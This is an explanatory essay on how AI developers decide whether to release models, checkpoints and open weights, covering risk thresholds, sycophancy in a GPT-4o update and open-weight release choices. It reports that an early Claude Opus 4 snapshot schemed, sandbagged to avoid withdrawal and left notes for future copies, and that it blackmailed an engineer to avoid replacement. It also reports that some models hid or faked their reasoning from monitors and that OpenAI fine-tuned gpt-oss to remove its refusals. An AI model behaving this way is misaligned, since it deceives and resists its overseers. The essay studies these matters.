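(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 8%.

A developer that waits for proof of danger would treat the model as safe. A developer that must rule out danger would have to decide whether an 8% chance that the model has the dangerous ability is low enough, and neither Anthropic nor Google gives a threshold. If the test could detect the ability 95% of the time, that chance would fall to about 2%. Better tests can therefore make release easier under the "cannot rule out" standard, whereas a developer that waits for proof can release more easily if its tests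 are poor.

Anthropic adopted a similar approach in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. Making that case became harder as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though it had determined that the model was below the threshold.

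That threshold shows how much can depend on the burden of proof. A developer crosses it if AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain, because the gains from the two years multiply. Doubling researchers' productivity might have a much smaller effect.

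In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated from the private version of the report that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. On those figures, a developer would not act if it waited for proof of danger, but it probably would if it had to rule the danger out.

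Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waits for the data could act too late. But outsiders can examine past measurements more easily than a company's private forecasts. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy allows such a pause whether or not a threshold requires one.

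No test can exclude a danger completely. If developers can never rule out serious abilities in strong models, every strong model will trigger the "cannot rule out" standard, and it will no longer help them distinguish between those models. The standard also covers only part of the decision. Doubt was enough for OpenAI to start treating Astra as possibly Critical, but it had to judge the safeguards sufficient before it could release the model, and it made that judgement itself.

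### An invented model under Google's framework

Suppose Google has trained a new model, Larch, and wants to offer it as a hosted service. Larch is good at programming, so the company is mainly concerned about cyberattacks. A model reaches Google's critical level for this danger if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The results below are invented.

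| Step | What happens | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the version | Google tests the release candidate and a helpful-only version | Whether the two are similar enough in ability |
| Draw out its ability | Larch solves 41 of 100 hacking tasks in one attempt each, and 58 with better tools and ten attempts | When testers have tried hard enough |
| Compare with the alert threshold | The score of 58 is above the threshold of 50 | Nothing in the comparison, but staff chose the 50 |
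| Decide whether it has reached the critical level | Experts conclude that it probably has | How lab tasks relate to real attacks, and what counts as severe harm |
| Test the safeguards | Filters stop 98% of disguised requests; red teamers find four jailbreaks, and Google fixes three | Whether the testers resemble real attackers, and how serious the fourth jailbreak is |
| Judge the remaining risk | Google writes a safety case and notes that a rival's public model is equally able and less protected | How much the rival's model reduces the harm that Larch would add |
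| Sign off | Google offers Larch to everyone with cyber requests filtered, gives vetted defenders fuller access and withholds the weights | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable for each group |

Google could easily have reached a different decision. If testers had stopped after one attempt per task, the score of 41 would not have set off the alert, and Google might have released Larch without a safety case for cyberattack. The experts could also have decided that a model scoring 58 was still far from the critical level. Under its framework, Google could then have raised the alert threshold if it still judged the risk acceptable.

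The comparison with the rival's model is also open to dispute. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, releasing Larch may add little harm. But by that reasoning, one company's careless release makes it easier for the next to justify its own, even if the total risk is high. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Google lists the comparison as one factor among several, so a more cautious committee could give it little weight and restrict Larch to vetted defenders based on the same test results.

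## Why are some checkpoints never released?

Developers never seriously consider releasing most of their checkpoints. They save these during training in case a run fails, or to see how the model is developing, and later versions replace them. However, in 2025, an outside tester advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. In 2026, both companies solved famous mathematical problems with models that customers could not buy.

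### Early, helpful-only and base versions

Early checkpoints are usually worse than the final model. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the earliest snapshots as frequently incoherent. They behaved differently from one conversation to the next and often played characters with goals of their own. When testers asked the snapshots about their goals, the answers ranged from spreading internet memes to ending human civilisation. The final model was much more stable and typically stated only harmless goals.

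Anthropic ran most of its tests for catastrophic risks on several of these snapshots and found that none was the best at everything. Some did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or working autonomously. The company's decision-makers received a report with the highest score any snapshot achieved in each area. If one snapshot scored 40 on biology and 60 on hacking, and another scored 55 and 45, the report would give 55 and 60, although no single snapshot has both abilities at that level. This cautious method protects against underestimating a risk because the release candidate happened to do badly on one test.

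A developer keeps helpful-only versions private because the lack of refusals that helps testers would also help criminals. Even these versions sometimes withhold detail for safety reasons. On one influenza test, Anthropic found plans to do so in about 2% of the helpful-only Opus 4's reasoning transcripts.

Developers keep using base models for years to make new models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update to a ChatGPT model involves new post-training of a base model. A rival with a copy of the base model could do the same, so a developer has a commercial reason to withhold it even after selling several models made from it.

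### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, to look for problems that its own staff might have missed. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Opus 4 to see how readily and how well it would sabotage or deceive. In most of the tests, Apollo instructed the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none of the tests used the kind of instructions that an ordinary assistant would get.

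The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept it up when testers asked follow-up questions. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malicious software, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also do badly on purpose when it found information suggesting that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Apollo thought that the snapshot's attempts to undermine its developers were unlikely to work, and that it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often when deception was useful.

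Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It thought the main cause was that the snapshot was too obedient to system prompts, the instructions that a business gives a model before a conversation starts. When a system prompt contained harmful instructions, early versions often complied, even with requests to plan terrorist attacks. When Anthropic tested them as the software behind a medical advice app that sold sham products, they complied in almost every case.

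While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but did not think the omission fully explained the problem, so it also made several other changes to the fine-tuning. The final model very rarely obeyed harmful system prompts, and when it did, someone had usually also written the beginning of its answer.

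Apollo's advice therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4, because they concerned different versions. However, Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the version it released. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, which led it to believe that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use. A contributor to an online discussion, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, found it strange that the company had not hired Apollo again. They still thought the system card was good overall, and that companies which neither admit such risks nor take reasonable precautions were far worse.

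*Notes on Claude 4 system card* gives a stronger reason for a second round of tests, which is that an obvious flaw can hide a subtler one. If testers wrongly attribute a deceptive act to obedience to the system prompt, reducing that obedience will not stop the deception. Anthropic wrote that obedience explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely", and repeating the tests would have been a direct way to find out how much of the behavior that obedience didn't explain was still there.

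Opus 4 still behaved badly in some tests when Anthropic released it. In one scenario, the model read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The model also generally kept going once it believed it had begun to escape from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic addressed this very late in training and with little success, so it relied on its security and on the model seldom starting such an attempt.

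It's hard to say how much difference Apollo's advice made. Anthropic already knew about the main problem, and an early snapshot was never likely to be released. But the advice also covered internal use, and a company often starts using a model internally long before it is finished.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had good test results but had drawn a vague complaint. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in reinforcement learning. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's sycophancy, or tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

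For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including most of those about behaviour. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process had no test for it. The safety tests that could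 block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update on 24 and 25 April, and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call." The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could reverse the update for all of them because it hosted the model and still had the older version.

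The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then used their approval to judge whether the training had worked. Such a test was unlikely to catch flattery, since people who enjoy being flattered will rate it highly both in training and in the test. The expert testers' evidence was less detailed, but it did not depend on user approval, the signal that had caused the problem.

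Afterwards, OpenAI began formally considering hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement or imperfect measurements, even if users in an A/B test like the model. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and promised to announce subtle updates, since it had not proactively announced this one.

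The new rule still leaves OpenAI to decide how much unease among testers is enough to block a release. Testers may also have felt that something was slightly off about earlier updates that turned out fine, but outsiders don't know how often. If it was common, a strict rule would block many good models, but if it was rare, OpenAI ignored a strong warning in April.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

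In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model had produced the company's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and got 372 groups of related results, with nearly every paper coming from a single prompt. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, so the cost of serving the model might be one obstacle to releasing it widely.

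OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly, without giving a date or condition for the release. Seven weeks later, on 24 November, Mills still described the model as unreleased.

A week before the manuscripts appeared, a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI and is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. Constantin reports that the group warned of a "two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". It also asked companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. These details would help others judge the work but would not let them try the model on their own problems.

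Some internal models may simply not have been released yet. OpenAI has kept models internal before and later released them or similar ones. In July 2025, one of its experimental models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reports that OpenAI did not expect to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that OpenAI had used an internal version of Astra, which it called its next major model, on ten long-standing problems. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, despite delaying parts of the model's development and release in August.

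Anthropic has been less forthcoming about the version of Claude that its staff used on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis concerns where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an "unreleased research version" had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this proven minimum to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

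On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a full proof he had produced with Claude. Mills identifies the model as an unreleased research version, though not necessarily the one from August. NPR's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), a story from the Associated Press, mentions no plan to release it. Anthropic did not respond to the agency's request for comment on the proof. The company had listed its shares the day before the announcement and may have had many reasons to say little, so its silence is not evidence that it considers the model too dangerous to release or that it intends to release it. Ten days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, which probably rules out an early launch whatever the original plan was.

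Mathematicians can check much of this work without access to the model. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and many of OpenAI's manuscripts also have Lean versions. These proofs are good evidence of what the models can do, but they don't help in judging whether the models are safe to release, so outsiders still depend on the companies for that.

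### What employees told Axios

Mills suggests that some of the strongest models may stay internal longer than Astra did. According to the sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' unreleased models can be released safely. Rapid gains in reasoning had made those models difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

The article gives two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, which can include getting around safety measures. The second is that models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers have often checked models by reading the reasoning that the models write out before answering, but newer models write out less of it. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely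 or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

If that is right, a developer needs better evidence to release a stronger model, but one of its main sources of evidence gets worse as models improve. More tests of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help.

Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some favoured keeping the most capable models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics.

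OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and includes its own use of models. For example, Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. In Mills's report, neither spokesperson confirms or denies the employees' account of particular models.

The article is good evidence of a serious internal debate, but it can't show what share of the staff holds each view. More than two dozen sources is a large number for a news story, but both companies have far more employees than that, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Some public statements do support the article's account. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and the company's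 pause came six days after the article.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Keeping the strongest models internal would not remove the danger. OpenAI had neither released nor monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its later rules cover monitoring during training and internal deployment, so they address possible harm from a model before there is a finished version to release or withhold.

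Internal versions can be riskier than the products made from them. They may be early checkpoints with unfixed problems, or helpful-only versions that don't refuse requests, and staff may give them access to powerful tools. Because of this kind of risk, Anthropic held a 24-hour review in February 2026 before letting staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

A company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of customers, and it can switch off an internal model without disrupting anyone's business. The break-in therefore does not show that internal use is more dangerous than release. But those advantages depend on the company actually watching. A company that skips tests because a model is "only internal" may lose more safety than it gains by withholding the model.

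### What researchers learn from old checkpoints

Scientists who study how models learn often want the checkpoints that developers throw away, because the final weights don't show when an ability or a fault appeared, or what caused it.

Some early checkpoints have problems that developers fix before release. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, for example, sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company from a fictional scenario in an Anthropic research paper. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 public transcripts from the paper, which had ended up in the pre-training data without the instructions that explained the fiction. Further training mostly fixed the problem. Someone with only the final weights might never have noticed it or found its source.

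Anthropic could investigate because it had the checkpoints and the data. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI gave everyone that opportunity on a smaller scale by publishing a family of models called Pythia. Stella Biderman and colleagues trained 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and released 154 checkpoints of each. Models that shared a dataset were trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher could look up which text had been used before any checkpoint.

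Biderman and colleagues studied memorisation, when a model can repeat passages from its training data word for word. They found that a passage's position in training made little difference to whether the model memorised it. A developer therefore can't protect private text simply by putting it early in the training data.

In another experiment, the team went back to a late checkpoint and repeated the rest of the training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Doing this for the last 7% or 21% of training reduced gender bias on the team's tests. Both versions were trained identically up to that checkpoint, so the team could attribute the difference to the changed text. Without the saved checkpoint, it would have had to retrain the whole model for each comparison.

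Models tend to answer questions better if the relevant terms appeared often in their training data. Pythia's checkpoints also showed that this link became clear only about 45% of the way through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 team also documented its models' branching training runs and released checkpoints from each stage, along with the data. Other researchers had found that some models improved at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded their answers at random, possibly because the models had already seen the test questions. The Olmo team could test this explanation because it could search its own training data and remove such questions. It found no similar improvement from random rewards, which is evidence for the explanation, though Olmo differs from the other models in many ways.

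Developers usually discard earlier checkpoints because they assume later ones are better, but that isn't always true. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, by Jacob Springer and colleagues, compared two checkpoints of an Olmo model with one billion parameters, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction training, the later checkpoint scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests, so the earlier one would have made the better assistant.

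The same openness would be much riskier for a leading model. Pythia and Olmo are too weak to carry out the attacks that worry Anthropic and OpenAI. Publishing every checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 would have given everyone permanent copies of versions that helped plan terrorist attacks when instructed to in a system prompt. It would also have shown rivals a lot about how Anthropic trains its models.

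But small models can't fully replace large ones in this research. The link between common terms and correct answers was largely absent from the smaller Pythia models, so a researcher with only those models would have missed it. Some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, such as a model hiding its reasoning, may likewise appear only in the models companies are least willing to publish.

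A developer could let approved researchers use old checkpoints on its own servers, much as Anthropic let Apollo test one. This would be enough to measure how a behaviour changes during training. Repeating the Pythia pronoun experiment would also require retraining the model from a checkpoint, so the developer would need to give researchers computing power and some control over the training data.

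## Why do open-weight developers publish some sizes and keep others?

A company can't recall published weights or stop people from retraining them, so it has to judge a model by what others could turn it into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that it is called a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems around the models and decide how to protect them.

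Most open-weight families come in several sizes, and developers often publish some and withhold others. The largest is usually the most capable, so a developer worried about misuse would withhold it. But a developer worried about revenue would also withhold it, as would one whose largest model had turned out badly.

### Llama 2's missing size

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version, but delayed its release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team," according to a footnote in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

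A shortage of time is a plausible reason for Meta to leave out a model size, because its red teaming was slow. More than 350 people took part, and they repeated the exercise over several months as new versions appeared. Meta measured progress by how many prompts that produced a bad answer each tester could write in an hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7B model. However, a shortage of time doesn't explain why Meta left out the 34B and published the more capable 70B.

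The scores Touvron and colleagues reported don't explain the choice either. In the table, the knowledge and mathematics scores are for the base models, and the last two scores are for the chat models made from them.

| Size | Knowledge (MMLU test) | Mathematics | Truthful and informative answers | Toxic answers | Published in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 45.3 | 14.6 | 57.04% | 0.00% | Yes |
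| 13B | 54.8 | 28.7 | 62.18% | 0.00% | Yes |
| 34B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 67.20% | 0.02% | No |
| 70B | 68.9 | 35.2 | 64.14% | 0.01% | Yes |

The 34B model gave the most truthful answers of the four, and almost none of its answers were toxic. It did worse than the 13B at mathematics but scored between the 13B and the 70B on most other tests, so the developer is unlikely to have withheld it for poor quality.

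Meta also had people rate the models' answers to 1,974 hostile prompts. The 34B broke the safety guidelines in 4.45% of its answers, compared with 3.88% for Falcon, another open model. The difference is about 11 answers and could easily be chance. Touvron and colleagues described the rates as low for every size of Llama 2, but showed the other three sizes' rates only on a chart, without exact figures. These tests can't replace the missing red teaming, in which people adapt their attacks to the model in front of them.

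It is hard to find a commercial reason for Meta to withhold the 34B Llama 2 model, since it gave away the stronger 70B model. The 34B model had also taken nearly a third of the computing time Meta used to pre-train the family, and the public could not use it.

Meta did use the delayed 34B model, though. The month after it released Llama 2, it released Code Llama, a family of programming models. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) explains that Meta started from the Llama 2 weights in each size, including the 34B, and trained them further on 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. Meta said that it had red-teamed Code Llama before the release. Meta appears never to have released the original 34B model, but a close relative was public within weeks, and anyone who wanted a general 34B chatbot could have tried to train one from it.

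Meta did not release a version of Code Llama that outscored the released models of the same size on HumanEval, a programming test. Rozière and colleagues reported that "Unnatural" Code Llama, with 34 billion parameters, solved 62.2% of the problems, while the best released model of that size solved 53.7%. They did not list "Unnatural" Code Llama among the variants for release.

### ESM3 and the missing viruses

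ESM3 is a language model for proteins. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, it learned by predicting missing parts of hundreds of millions of protein sequences, and it can generate sequences for new proteins. Researchers used it to design a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its closest known natural relative.

EvolutionaryScale published the weights of a small version of its protein model ESM3 in 2024, but not those of the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. It also left viruses and "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates most strictly, out of the small version's training data. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a different biological model, compares this exclusion with two other precautions. The developers of Evo, which works with DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes,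 the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The AlphaFold 3 web server refuses to make predictions for certain viral proteins.

AlphaFold's developers could put the block on the server because they hosted the model. For Evo and the open ESM3, the developers built the restriction into the training instead. A user could still try to add the missing knowledge by training the model on viral sequences from elsewhere, but this takes more skill than deleting a filter.

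EvolutionaryScale had a clear safety reason for removing the data. Its reason for withholding the 98B version is less clear, because it could have removed the same data from that version and published it too. It may have thought that filtering was not enough protection for such a capable model. It may also have wanted to sell access, since a model that designs proteins is valuable to drug companies even if its training data included no viruses.

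### Behemoth, the teacher

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, as a "teacher" for distilling smaller models. Meta did not go on to release Behemoth. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes compiled from public material, ends its release chronology with the preview.

That chronology doesn't show what decided the matter. Meta may have had a safety concern, but it had no general rule against releasing the weights of its largest model, since in 2024 it published those of Llama 3.1, including the 405B size, on the day it announced them. Poor quality would have been a sufficient reason, because anyone can test an open model and a disappointing flagship would embarrass the company.

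Cost may also have mattered. Meta could get a good deal of value from Behemoth without releasing it, by using it as a teacher for smaller models that are cheaper to run. The preview also let Meta take credit for a model that outsiders couldn't test, as critics had accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, called 120b and 20b, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The larger model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes, which many personal computers have.

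As released, OpenAI's 120b model stayed below the company's High threshold for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. But an attacker could modify it, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the attacker's role in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect its own training data, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

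The OpenAI team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The model soon refused almost nothing, and its general ability did not decline. The team then trained one version on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI kept all these versions private.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a stronger hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the High threshold. If the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below the threshold too. They also compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which anyone could already download. If these were about as good as gpt-oss, publishing it would add little to what attackers had.

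Retraining greatly raised the model's scores on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3 on every OpenAI biology test except one, where it was one point ahead.

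The extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that more hacking practice didn't fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. On professional-level hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts against a private copy of some software, but would risk discovery on a live system.

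The retrained gpt-oss was generally better at biology than the other open models, though on most tests at least one of them came close. OpenAI did not retrain the other models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the testing, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss would therefore add less risk than before, even though the model was no less capable.

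A rule based only on added risk would again let many small gains add up. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider total risk as well. For gpt-oss, the comparison with o3 served as the check on total risk.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. It gave them an early draft and some unpublished details, and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

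Some of these changes made the test harder to pass. OpenAI added training data on fixing laboratory procedures, the biology skill in which the model was furthest behind experts. It also replaced an outdated virology test and added a test on procedures that had never appeared online, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Other changes made the report clearer, for instance by separating failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

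OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations from its reviewers. The most important was to give the model several tries at each step of every test and keep the best one. The other two were to drop one laboratory test from its thresholds and to compare how open and closed models refuse requests. OpenAI had tried the first on some hacking tests and expected little benefit from using it in every test. Its published results support this for hacking, where none of the extra methods added more than four percentage points. The evidence is weaker for biology, where the team tried a different technique, a vote among several answers, on one multiple-choice test.

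The outside reviewers checked the quality of the evidence by assessing the method. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group judged the results, and OpenAI decided how much risk to accept.

The study also gives some reason to doubt partial filtering. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biology from the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, which it had not done for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they did about equally well on biology tests. This suggests that a developer should test a filtered model before assuming that the filter worked. It doesn't show that filtering is useless, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject entirely, as EvolutionaryScale tried to do with viruses.

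OpenAI had good evidence that publishing gpt-oss was fairly safe by its own standards. The choice also suited its business. The larger gpt-oss model was better than o3-mini and came close to o4-mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper hosted models, while the company kept the weights of the stronger o3 private. A developer that cared only about safety might have made the same choice as one that cared only about sales.

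### Opening the largest model

In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its largest model, Kimi K3. It first launched the model as a hosted service on 16 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced it as the company's most capable model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said the model's performance approached that of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The company released the weights on 27 July, according to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026).

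Moonshot could have used the eleven days of hosted access as a short staged release, watching for misuse before giving up control of the model. It had announced the 27 July deadline in advance, though. A fixed date gives defenders time to prepare, but it works as a safety check only if the developer is willing to delay the release.

Moonshot had a strong commercial reason to publish K3's weights. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own machines, so the model could spread further than Moonshot's servers allowed. A developer with enough servers to meet demand would have had less to gain from publishing.

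Commey lists other ways a company can profit from opening a model. It can draw developers to its tools, make its format the standard or undercut a competitor that charges for something similar, while any harm from misuse falls on other people. Offering a model only as a hosted service brings in subscriptions and data about how customers use it. Either choice can therefore be profitable without being good for the public.

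Few people can run K3 themselves. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Holding it in memory would take about 20 of the chips that can each hold the larger gpt-oss model, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. These requirements keep out both a lone criminal at home and a small hospital that wants to protect its own network. They would not stop a government or a large criminal group, and anyone else may be able to rent K3 from a company that hosts it.

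Other Chinese developers have withheld the weights of their largest models. In 2025 Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen 3 models but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. This is a common commercial arrangement in which the free models attract developers, some of whom later pay for the best one. Alibaba can also earn money from its open models when customers run them on its cloud computing service.

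Meta's current position is harder to establish. In *Llama 2*, the company argued that open release would let more people find and fix problems, and said it expected the benefits to outweigh the harm if developers released models safely. *Meta's Next AI Model for Developers Has Been Delayed Again*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that Meta has postponed developers' access to its next major model several times without setting a new date. This second-hand evidence of a delay doesn't establish whether Meta intends to publish the weights.

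### Parameter count as a measure of danger

Within a model family, size is a reasonable guide to ability. The Llama 2 models were all trained on the same amount of data, and their scores on knowledge tests rose steadily from the 7B to the 70B. GPT-2's text also became more convincing with size. A developer without time for a better assessment can reasonably start by assuming that its largest model is the most dangerous.

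Size is a much less reliable guide to ability across model families than within one. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 26.2% of the HumanEval programming problems, and Llama 2 70B solved 30.5%. Rozière and colleagues reported 38.4% for the 7B version of Code Llama specialised for Python. A rule that allowed developers to publish 7B models but not 70B ones would have allowed this model and blocked Llama 2 70B, which scored lower.

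A model's parameter count can also be ambiguous. Like many recent models, gpt-oss is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters to process each token. The larger version has 5.6 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but only 1.4 times as many are active for each token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). The effect of a size limit on these two models could therefore be quite different depending on whether it applies to total or active parameters.

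How much size matters also depends on the task. With tools, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 98.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition and the larger scored 97.9%. On graduate-level science questions without tools, the smaller scored 71.5% and the larger 80.1%. On a set of health conversations, the smaller scored 42.5% and the larger 57.6%. OpenAI attributed the smaller model's weakness on the science questions to its size, because those questions require more knowledge. Parameter count may therefore predict dangers that depend on broad knowledge, as many biological ones do, better than dangers that depend mainly on reasoning.

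Distillation further weakens the link between a model's size and its capabilities. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models distilled from it. A developer that keeps a large model private but publishes smaller models distilled from it has withheld only part of what the large model can do, and the sizes of the smaller models don't show how much of that capability they gained.

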